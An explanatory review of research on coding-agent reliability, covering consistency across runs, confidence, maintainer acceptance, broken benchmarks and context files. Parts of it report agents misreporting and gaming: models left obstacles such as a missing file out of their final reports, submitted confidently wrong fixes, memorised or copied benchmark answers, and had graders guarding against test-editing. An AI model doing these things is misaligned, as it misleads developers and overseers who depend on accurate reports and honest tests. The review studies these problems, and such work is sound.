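Larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they know more ways to do a task. Agents cope better with broken tools than with reworded instructions. When instructions were reworded, the agents in the tracker kept 76% to 96% of their normal success rate. Rewording had a greater effect on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a completely different search.

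### Whether agents know when they will fail

To measure predictability, the Princeton team asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task.

Newer models are better calibrated. But an agent that is 80% confident in every result and right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't show which fifth of its work is wrong. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every success got a higher confidence than every failure.

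In the tracker, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent has the lowest score. Given one correct and one wrong result from this agent, a person who trusted the one it was more confident about would be right about 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

On GAIA, most models' confidence gives some indication of whether they succeeded, but this signal has mostly become weaker in newer models. On τ-bench, it has improved somewhat, though from a very low level. For most models, accepting only the most confident answers was no better than accepting answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

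Asking the agent is a crude method, and a separate model that examines the whole run might do better. Rabanser and colleagues chose to ask the agent because anyone who uses these models can do so, while other methods cost more or need access that the companies don't give.

### ExpertCrowd-SWE

Neither GAIA nor τ-bench tests programming in a large codebase, and the Princeton team used fairly simple harnesses instead of products such as Claude Code or Codex. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence about code, from seven current models that each attempted 100 programming tasks five times.

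The tasks come from 87 open-source projects in 11 languages. For each task, an engineer who knows the codebase wrote a request of typically about 150 words and a hidden solution that typically changed about 470 lines. The agent worked without internet access and couldn't ask questions.

The engineer also wrote a grader, which usually has about ten criteria with weights that add up to 1. Nearly all of them run the changed code and check what it does, so an agent doesn't have to copy the engineer's approach. Two further rules represent things that a maintainer would insist on:

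- A blocker is a criterion that the change must meet. If it doesn't, the grader caps the score, for example at 0.60.
- A gate is a condition that carries no weight, such as leaving the project's own tests unedited. If the change fails a gate, it scores 0.

For example, a change that meets criteria worth 0.85 but fails a blocker might score 0.60. If the agent also edited the project's tests to make them pass, a gate could reduce the score to 0. Blockers lowered the scores of 7.8% of runs, and gates reduced the scores of another 2.3% to 0. Only 14 of the tasks have gates.

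Before using a grader, the team confirmed that it gave full marks to the engineer's solution and no marks to an unchanged codebase. For some tasks, they also checked that it accepted a different correct solution or rejected a deliberate cheat.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
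| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The average score includes partial credit, so it isn't a success rate. Opus met about two thirds of the weighted criteria, but it met all of them in only about one run in four. A half-finished change may still save a developer some time, though someone has to work out what is missing.

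Opus and Astra are statistically tied on average score. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.4 points in Astra's favour to 9.7 in Opus's. Opus got full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. But Opus got full credit in all five runs on only 9 of its 47 tasks (19%), while Astra did on 15 of its 36 (42%). The gap between 9 tasks and 15 could be chance, but Astra's scores also varied only about half as much between runs of the same task.

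Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest that Opus suits a user who can make several attempts and check them, while Astra suits one who needs a single attempt to be right. However, the check in this experiment was a grader that an expert had written for that exact task.

### Success is concentrated in certain tasks

Both leaders succeed every time far more often than their average success rates would suggest. If Opus had the same 26.6% chance of full credit on each task, it would get full credit five times in a row with probability 0.266^5, or about 0.13%. That is roughly one task in 750, whereas it actually did so on 9 in 100. It would also get full credit at least once on about 79 tasks instead of 47. The same calculation for three models gives:

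| Model | At least once: expected | At least once: actual | All five times: expected | All five times: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79 | 47 | 0.13 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74 | 36 | 0.07 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 25 | less than 0.001 | 1 |

Opus earned full credit in 133 runs, 45 of them on the 9 tasks it always completed. The other 88 successes came from 190 runs on the 38 tasks with mixed results, a rate of 46%. Astra had mixed results on 21 tasks and succeeded in 40% of its runs on them. Both models therefore fall between the two imaginary assistants described at the start, one that always succeeds on certain tasks and one that might fail on anything, with Astra closer to the first.

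This also affects how much a single success means. Of Astra's 117 full-credit runs, 75 (64%) came from tasks it completed all five times. For Opus, the share was 34%. Even five successes in five runs are only moderate evidence about one task, because the true success rate could still be as low as about 55%, at 95% confidence.

Vrdoljak and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could predict which tasks were safe, and the Princeton results suggest that asking the agent wouldn't help much. A team would probably have to learn which tasks are safe from its own records.

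A model's average benchmark score can be stable even when its results on the same task vary a lot from run to run. When the researchers repeated the whole benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1's average score hardly changed, with an interval of 0.4 points either way, yet its scores varied more within a task than any other model's. Its good and bad runs averaged out over 100 tasks, but they wouldn't for a developer with only one task.

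Within each model, the number of steps in a run had almost no relation to the score. Astra took a median of 33 steps, and Opus took 160. An agent may take more steps because it is lost or because it is checking its work, so counting steps is a poor way to predict whether a run will fail.

### How representative the tasks are

Toptal, which sells the work of freelance engineers, made the benchmark and chose the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models. It may have an interest in showing that AI still falls short of experts, although it has published 24 of the tasks and their graders. Choosing hard tasks is a more important problem because it excludes many that the models would complete every time. Success rates on ordinary requests should be higher and probably more consistent.

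When a run reached the limit on steps or output, the researchers left it out and ran the task again. They excluded 27 of Opus's runs and 55 of Gemini's this way, but none of Astra's. This makes the results look better than they should, because a developer would count a run that never finishes as a failure. If Opus's 27 excluded runs had each scored zero, its average would have been about 64%, level with Astra's.

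### SWE Atlas

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a second programming benchmark, shows the same concentration in other kinds of work. It tested models three times on each of 284 tasks, which involve answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, or refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The company Scale AI made the benchmark, and the models are a generation older than those in ExpertCrowd-SWE.

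The last column of the table shows what pass^3 would be if every task were equally hard for the model.

| Model and harness | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 34.9% | 22.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% | 3.2% |

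Raghavendra and colleagues report that scores fall by a factor of two to three between pass@3 (at least one success in three runs) and pass^3 (success in all three). Models with similar average scores can also differ in consistency. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are only about 3 points apart on a single run, but Opus completed 23% of the tasks in all three runs, compared with 14% for Sonnet.

The harness may affect occasional success more than reliable success. GPT-5.4's pass@1 was 43.5% in Codex and 38.0% in a minimal harness that offered only a command line, but its pass^3 was nearly the same in both, at 29.2% and 28.9%. The pattern is much weaker for Opus 4.7, which gained about 3 points on pass@1 and 2 on pass^3 from its own company's harness, and with three runs per task it could easily be chance.

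Some of the inconsistency could come from the grading. An AI model judges many of the criteria in SWE Atlas, and an answer passes only if it meets all the required ones. When the model graded the same 30 answers five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 checks. The other four checks could still have changed the result for up to four of the 30 answers.

### Harmless variation and consistent failure

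Some of the variation these experiments measure is harmless. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to make a login form check what users type. It might start with the web page, the server or the tests, and still produce a correct form each time. Their measures of the mix and order of actions count this as inconsistency. A company that has to audit how an agent works may care about it, but most developers probably won't.

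Those two measures together make up only a ninth of the overall reliability score, and variation in cost makes up another ninth. Leaving out all three would raise the most accurate agent's score from 0.85 to about 0.88, roughly the same as the highest-scoring agent's. So part of its apparent unreliability comes from doing the same work in different ways or at different cost.

An agent that fails the same tasks every time also scores high on consistency, which is mostly why the least accurate agent in the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80. A fault in the harness can raise the score too. Researchers at Princeton University found that a missing software component had made agents fail every GAIA task that involved an Excel file, which made them perfectly consistent on those tasks. The researchers have since fixed this, along with several ways in which agents could look up the answers.

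Coding assistants can also fail the same task on every run. One SWE Atlas task asked for a new method that would run a piece of code once and return the saved result on later calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a version that ran the code again every time, and it failed the same test in all three runs. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs on a task about cancelling background jobs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had half of Opus's overall score, averaged 75.6%. More attempts with Opus probably wouldn't have helped on this task, but switching to DeepSeek would have.

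## Maintainers' review of code that passes its tests

Code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to merge. When METR asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed, they rejected more than half. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

### What tests leave out

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that SWE-bench Verified has two sets of tests for each issue. One set fails on the old code and passes once someone has fixed the problem. The other covers features that already worked and should still work after the fix. The assistant sees neither set, and the issue counts as solved only if every test passes.

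Passing tests doesn't show whether a change is easy to read, edits files it had no reason to touch, or breaks something that no test covers. One task in METR's *Research Update* (2025) asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text and counts an emoji as one character, even if the computer stores it as several. The human solution calls a separate function to count the characters. The agent's solution adds three input checks and a new helper that finds every boundary between characters. Tests can't distinguish two versions that return the same results, but the maintainers would have to look after the extra code for years.

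Tests reveal even less about refactoring (reorganising existing code). If the tests pass before and after, nothing they cover has broken, but the code may be no better. Reviewers seem to take this into account. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers about their willingness to accept changes without further explanation once automatic checks had passed. For refactors, 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI-written change than a human-written one, and 21 were more willing. For added tests, the gap was smaller, at 81 to 39. Some of this reluctance could be dislike of AI, so a fair comparison has to hide who wrote the code.

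### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

METR made such a comparison in March 2026. It recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified, with each model getting one attempt per issue. METR didn't tell them which changes came from an AI, though they may sometimes have guessed.

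The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub and either accepted it or requested revisions. METR removed stray debugging files and told the maintainers not to mind missing tests, both of which favoured the AI. The maintainers couldn't run the tests themselves, but they knew that the changes had passed. The main analysis assumes that the maintainers would have rejected any change that failed the tests.

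The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Some rejections therefore reflect differences of opinion between reviewers. To correct for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its corrected score is 50%, meaning they accepted its changes half as often as the human-written ones.

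The models' test scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates before the correction and 24.2 points higher after it, with a standard error of 2.7 for the corrected figure. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that the maintainers accepted their code on about 23%, or about 33% after the correction.

The correction is uncertain because 47 changes is a small sample. The 95% interval for the true human acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margin doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points at 54% and about 29 at 80%, so it is clear either way. The maintainers may also have recognised some human changes as code already in their projects, which would have made the 68% too high and the correction too small.

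The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's unclear whether pytest has higher standards or had a stricter reviewer.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. Both numbers are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are short.

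### Why the maintainers refused changes

The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Some changes had poor code quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke other code in the project, and some didn't fix the issue properly, even though they had passed tests written to check that.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but it produced working fixes with poor code quality for many issues on which 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

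A developer can often fix poor-quality code in a few minutes, so Opus 4 was probably more useful than its acceptance rate suggests. The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being mergeable. When METR counted changes that were more than 80% of the way there as successes, the uncorrected gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about a third of the rejected changes were nearly finished.

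METR's smaller study of August 2025 estimated how long the repairs would take. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Human solutions to these tasks averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes in full, and none was ready to merge.

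Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't work correctly. The staff estimated that fixing them would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the 1.3 hours the tasks had taken the original developers. Code that isn't ready to merge can therefore still save time, although reviewing it reduces the saving.

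These estimates are rough because the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers and only four changes had passed their tests. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and need strict standards for documentation and style. Someone writing a small program alone could ignore many of these faults.

### First drafts from older models

In METR's 2026 study, the agents couldn't revise their work after a reviewer commented. Human contributors usually can, and the human changes in the comparison were finished versions. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce mergeable code, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. The study measures the quality of the agents' first drafts, so a team that sends comments back to the agent should get more usable changes.

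The models are also old. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models probably do better. Vrdoljak and colleagues tested newer models on ExpertCrowd-SWE, but a program rather than a maintainer applied the benchmark's blockers and gates.

It is unclear how fast acceptance was improving, even among the older models. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

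Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* concluded from METR's data that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compared three patterns by fitting each to all but one of the data points, predicting the missing one, and repeating this for every point. A flat line had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step up in late 2024 and 0.0129 for a rising line.

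This is weak evidence. Converted to percentage points, the typical errors were about 11, 11 and 10. With only five models, a flat line can easily have the smallest error even if acceptance is rising, because one unusual model can tilt a sloping line a lot. Commenters on the forum version of *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the sample mixed flagship models with cheaper ones and ended before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many users found noticeably better. The analysis also ignores the change in the reasons for rejection, which was a real improvement.

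### When the tests are wrong

Correct code can also fail its tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or description.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make Pylint, a code-checking tool, read type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a function expects. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the issue, so a working solution that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't requested. For example, one problem description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the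 tests came from a change that fixed three.

The 59.4% applies to problems chosen because a model had struggled with them, so it isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. It is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If none of those could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The record at the time was already 80.9%.

Memorization can raise a model's score. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the option from the software's release notes.

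OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. A separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

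Some of these tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, lax tests were the fault the engineers chose most often. One commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* independently checked the whole set and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This is reasonably close to OpenAI's estimate, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

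The best model had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes could be due to lax tests, and others to memorised or copied answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

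Faulty tests also affect METR's comparison, which assumed that maintainers would reject everything the tests rejected. METR checked this assumption on 27 issues and found one where the tests had rejected a valid change. This is consistent with OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 often failed, and a faulty test changes the result only when an assistant writes a correct solution. But METR's sample was small, and the issues weren't chosen at random. At the top of the 95% interval, maintainers would accept about 19% of the changes that fail the tests, and the corrected gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12.

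Maintainers make mistakes too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. On the main workload, 18 worked as intended, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Of the 28 changes whose tests the researchers could compare, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests couldn't have shown that the fix worked.

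In practice, maintainers sometimes reject code for reasons other than its quality. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed some pull requests because they broke a project's AI policy or merely looked AI-made, and closed most without comment. METR's blind review is therefore better evidence about the code itself.

### Wrong work that looks finished

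An assistant's failures are easier to handle if it stops without submitting anything. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often this happens across 1,000 runs, in which four models each attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks five times in a simple harness. Mehta recorded whether each run submitted a change and whether the change passed the tests.

| Model | Runs that handed in a change | Runs that solved the task | Share of handed-in changes that failed | Tasks with five changes handed in, all failing |
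|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 33% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 56% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 29% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 82% | 33 |

GPT-5 submitted a change every time, but more than half of its changes were wrong. Gemini submitted the fewest changes and solved slightly more tasks than GPT-5. On one task, Gemini repeated the same search commands in all five runs until it reached the 250-step limit. These runs wasted money, but it was obvious that they had not produced a finished fix.

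Repeating a task doesn't always expose a silent failure, because an assistant can be consistently wrong. In one task, the astronomy library Astropy was converting a certain kind of data automatically, and the correct fix was to delete four lines. In all five of its runs, Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning that it would change in future. GPT-5 made the same mistake in all of its runs.

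GPT-5's wrong changes for a task were about as similar to one another as its changes for that task in general, so agreement between runs is poor evidence that they are right. On a scale of textual similarity from 0 to 1, its repeated failures averaged 0.27, and all its changes for the same task averaged 0.29. Mehta compared the wrong changes and concluded that the models kept rebuilding the same wrong fix. Those changes did resemble each other far more than changes for unrelated tasks, but any two attempts at the same task will have a lot in common.

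Faulty tests may explain some of these failures. Every model failed 8 of the 50 tasks in every run, and Mehta suggests that the obvious reading of those issues leads away from the correct fix. But a vague description combined with overly strict tests would also make every model fail, and OpenAI found many such tasks in this benchmark. Even excluding those 8 tasks, there are at least 11 on which GPT-5 submitted five wrong changes.

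In a second experiment, Mehta applied the correct fix before giving the agent the original bug report. All four models still edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of their runs, with GPT-5 doing so least often. A bug report encourages an edit, so the models might do better if asked whether the bug still existed.

Extra instructions made little difference. When Mehta told the models to explain the bug before editing anything, Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. When GPT-5 was told to write a failing test first, its success rate was 44.0%, although the number of tasks it always got silently wrong fell from 19 to 16. An assistant that has misunderstood a bug will probably write a test based on the same misunderstanding.

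### Obstacles missing from the final message

An assistant can also run into a problem and not mention it in its final message. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, leaving out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to the summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), they otherwise performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

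*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports similar complaints from some early testers, who found that the models declared tasks complete too soon, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements. These are individual impressions, so they don't show how common the problem is.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions the company added to Codex substantially reduced the omissions. Instructions may have worked better here than in Mehta's experiment because the model had already run into the obstacle and only had to report it. A model that has misread a bug report hasn't detected a problem to report. Teams that use GPT-6.2 in a different harness may need to add similar instructions.

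If an agent stops and reports that a settings file is missing, the developer can supply the file and start again, but if the agent invents the settings and reports success, the developer has to find the problem in review. If the developer misses it, colleagues may build on the faulty code before anyone notices, and the time lost can exceed what the agent saved on many successful tasks.

Silent failures also make the successes more work, because the developer has to check everything. At the rates Mehta measured, GPT-5 would submit 100 changes for 100 tasks, and 56 would be wrong. Gemini would submit 70, of which 20 would be wrong, and its other 30 failures would be obvious. If reviewers caught 90% of the wrong changes, they would miss between five and six of GPT-5's and two of Gemini's, even though Gemini would solve only about six more tasks.

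## Experiments on supplying conventions and reference files

Giving a coding assistant a project's conventions makes it follow them more often, but most experiments have found no clear effect on whether its code passes the tests. There is much less evidence on whether supplying conventions makes the assistant more consistent across runs.

### Why missing context makes results vary

Most requests leave some decisions open. Suppose a developer asks for a page that exports invoices as a spreadsheet. The assistant has to decide whether to load the invoices all at once or in batches, where to check the user's permissions, how to write dates, which library to use and where to put the tests. With two reasonable options for each decision, there are 32 possible versions of the page, and all of them might pass the same tests.

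If each run picks the more common option 80% of the time, independently for each decision, two runs make the same five choices only about 15% of the time. Even if the team always prefers the more common option, only about a third of runs (0.8^5) match all five preferences. A better model can't fully solve this, because the request doesn't specify which option the team wants. The model can look at the existing code, but it may contain examples of both.

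A context file settles some of these decisions in advance. A short one might look like this:

```
- Use pnpm, not npm.
- Run the tests for the files you changed. The full suite takes 20 minutes.
- Put all database queries in src/queries/.
- Store money as whole cents.
- Do not edit anything in src/generated/.
```

The developer can also name a reference file in the request: "Build the invoice export page like `export-customers.ts`, including the permission check and the batches, but use the new `formatDate` function for dates." This settles most of the decisions, so the developer doesn't have to describe each one.

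Many projects already have context files. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that 98.2% of the projects it examined had at least one rule in theirs. On average, 53% of the statements were rules, 30% described the project, and the rest were references such as commands and links.

### Effects on passing tests

The most thorough experiment so far is *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zurich. It tested four agents: Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and Qwen Code with a small open model. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects had no context files, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written context files.

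Each agent attempted each task once without a context file and once with a file it had generated using its maker's recommended command. It also attempted the new tasks with the developers' own file. The table shows the average changes compared with having no file. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the file had no effect.

| Tasks | Context file | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
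|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| New tasks | Generated | −2 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| New tasks | Written by developers | +2.4 points | 0.21 | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant. A small benefit from the developers' files is still possible, since a p-value of 0.21 implies a 95% interval of very roughly −1 to +6 points. Agents did significantly better with those files than with the generated ones, by about 4 points. Claude Code was the only agent that did best with no file.

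The agents acted on what was in the context files. They ran uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the codebase didn't help the agents find the right files any sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it searched for the context file and read it several times, although the text was already in its context.

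The generated files didn't help, partly because they mostly repeated existing documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation, generated files raised success by an average of 2.7 points for the three agents they tested. A generated file may therefore be worth having in a project with almost no documentation.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran each task three times with Claude Code and Codex. The agents received no context, the whole context file in every run, or topic pages they could open when needed. Across 288 runs on 17 tasks from three projects, Claude Code succeeded 53% of the time with no context and 56% with either form of context. Codex succeeded 59% of the time with no context, 57% with the whole file and 53% with the topic pages.

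These differences could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculates that the experiment would have failed to detect even a 30-point improvement 43% of the time.

Khatri also examined runs that had failed only a few tests, and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one case, an agent knew which arguments a function should reject but wrote the check incorrectly. In another, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but it waited for a request to fail and then retried. The second case is less convincing, because a line saying that the project refreshes tokens in advance might have prevented the mistake. The project's real context file didn't help, though, as Claude Code solved that task in two of three runs with no context, one of three with the file and none of three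 with the topic pages.

At least one other evaluation, cited in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), found that rules files did help agents complete tasks.

### Why some files save time and others add cost

In another experiment, context files made an agent faster. For *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell from 99 seconds to 70, and the median amount of text the model wrote fell by 17%. They didn't test whether the code was correct, but they checked 50 of the tasks for obviously empty or unrelated changes. The Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the AGENTS.md format, warns against reading these figures as evidence of better code.

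Khatri suggests that the studies may disagree because they used different agents, and describes Gloaguen's agents as Claude-based. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex with GPT-5.2, which is closely related to the model Lulla and colleagues used. That agent took slightly more steps when it had the developers' files.

The content of the files is a more likely explanation. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing instructions from the generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 16% on SWE-bench Lite and 21% on the new tasks, with no significant change in success. One project in Khatri's experiment had a file with the opposite kind of instruction, a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. That result comes from only a few tasks, and Codex didn't get faster.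 Still, it makes sense that telling an agent to test more would add cost and that warning it about slow tests would save time.

The type of task may matter too. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines. Finding the right command or folder takes up a larger share of such a short job, so a file that supplies it can save proportionally more time.

### Following a project's rules

The tests in these experiments mainly check what the code does, so they miss much of what a team wants from a conventions file. In METR's study, one reason maintainers gave for rejecting code that had passed its tests was that it ignored the project's standards.

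In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) took 823 rules from the contributor documentation of 12 well-known Python projects and wrote a program to check whether each rule was followed. Four models in two harnesses then attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agents also had to write a pull request and commit messages, which are short descriptions of the saved changes.

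In one condition, the agents received links to the documentation and were told to look at it before starting. They broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. For example, one piece of code passed all of Django's tests but used `assertTrue` where Django's guidelines require `assertIs`. When the researchers put all the rules in a local file and told the agents to read it, compliance rose by 8.75 points, but the share of tasks solved hardly changed.

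The table shows how often the agents followed each kind of rule in one of the harnesses, OpenHands.

| Kind of rule | With links to the documentation | With the rules in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Commit messages and version control | 63% | 90% |
| Pull request and release details | 40% | 59% |
| Code quality checks | 42% | 54% |
| Use of AI, including disclosure | 21% | 31% |
| Tests | 71% | 75% |
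| Language and framework style | 84% | 86% |
| Documentation | 62% | 63% |

The file helped most with conventions that an agent couldn't guess from general knowledge of good programming. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask forbids one. Most language and framework style is more standard, and the agents already followed it 84% of the time. The agents followed rules about disclosing the use of AI least often, even with those rules in a file.

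Links worked badly because the agents rarely used them. They tried to open the documentation in only 29% of runs and got any of the rules in 13%. One model, Kimi K2.5, didn't reliably open the local file either. It did so in 43% of runs in the other harness, and its compliance rose by only one point. A team that wants an agent to know a rule should therefore put it in a file that the harness loads automatically.

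The exact percentages are uncertain. Human reviewers accepted 87% of a sample of the checking programs, so some of the recorded violations are probably wrong. The rules also come from the projects' current documentation, while the tasks use old versions of the code, so an agent could break a current rule by copying the code around it.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, compared explicit rules with a general overview of the codebase. Their system, RepoNorm, collects rules from a project's documentation and code and sorts them by the folders they apply to. Three fairly small models attempted 121 tasks with nothing extra, with a generated overview, or with RepoNorm's rules. The table shows how often the models followed rules about tests, documentation, changelogs, style and similar parts of a contribution.

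| Model | Nothing extra | Overview | Explicit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 35% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25% | 26% | 33% |

Here too, the overview made little difference. The explicit rules helped all three models, though even the best model broke about half of them. On one task for Jinja, a tool for generating web pages, Qwen's change passed all 171 checks of the code's behavior but left out a required changelog entry. Jinja's contribution guide mentioned the changelog, but the task description didn't, and Qwen had received no extra guidance in that run.

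Success rates were 6 to 9 points higher with the explicit rules than with nothing extra, but no gain was statistically significant. Few changes passed every test and followed every applicable rule. DeepSeek produced 10 such changes in 121 tasks with the rules and 4 without them.

Some evidence also comes from real projects. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied open-source projects that had adopted coding agents as their first AI tool. Code complexity then rose by 53% in projects without shared AI configuration files and by 27% in projects with them. But teams that write these files may also be more careful in general or use better models, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis to test.

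### Whether repeated runs become more alike

An assistant that follows a convention more often should also behave more consistently from run to run. None of these studies reports pass^k (the chance that all k runs succeed) for following a convention, but a rough calculation suggests the effect could be large. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, the file raised compliance with the commit rules from 63% to 90%. If every run had the same chance of following a given rule, five runs would all follow it 10% of the time without the file and 59% with it. The real improvement is probably smaller, because agents may nearly always follow some rules and nearly always break others.

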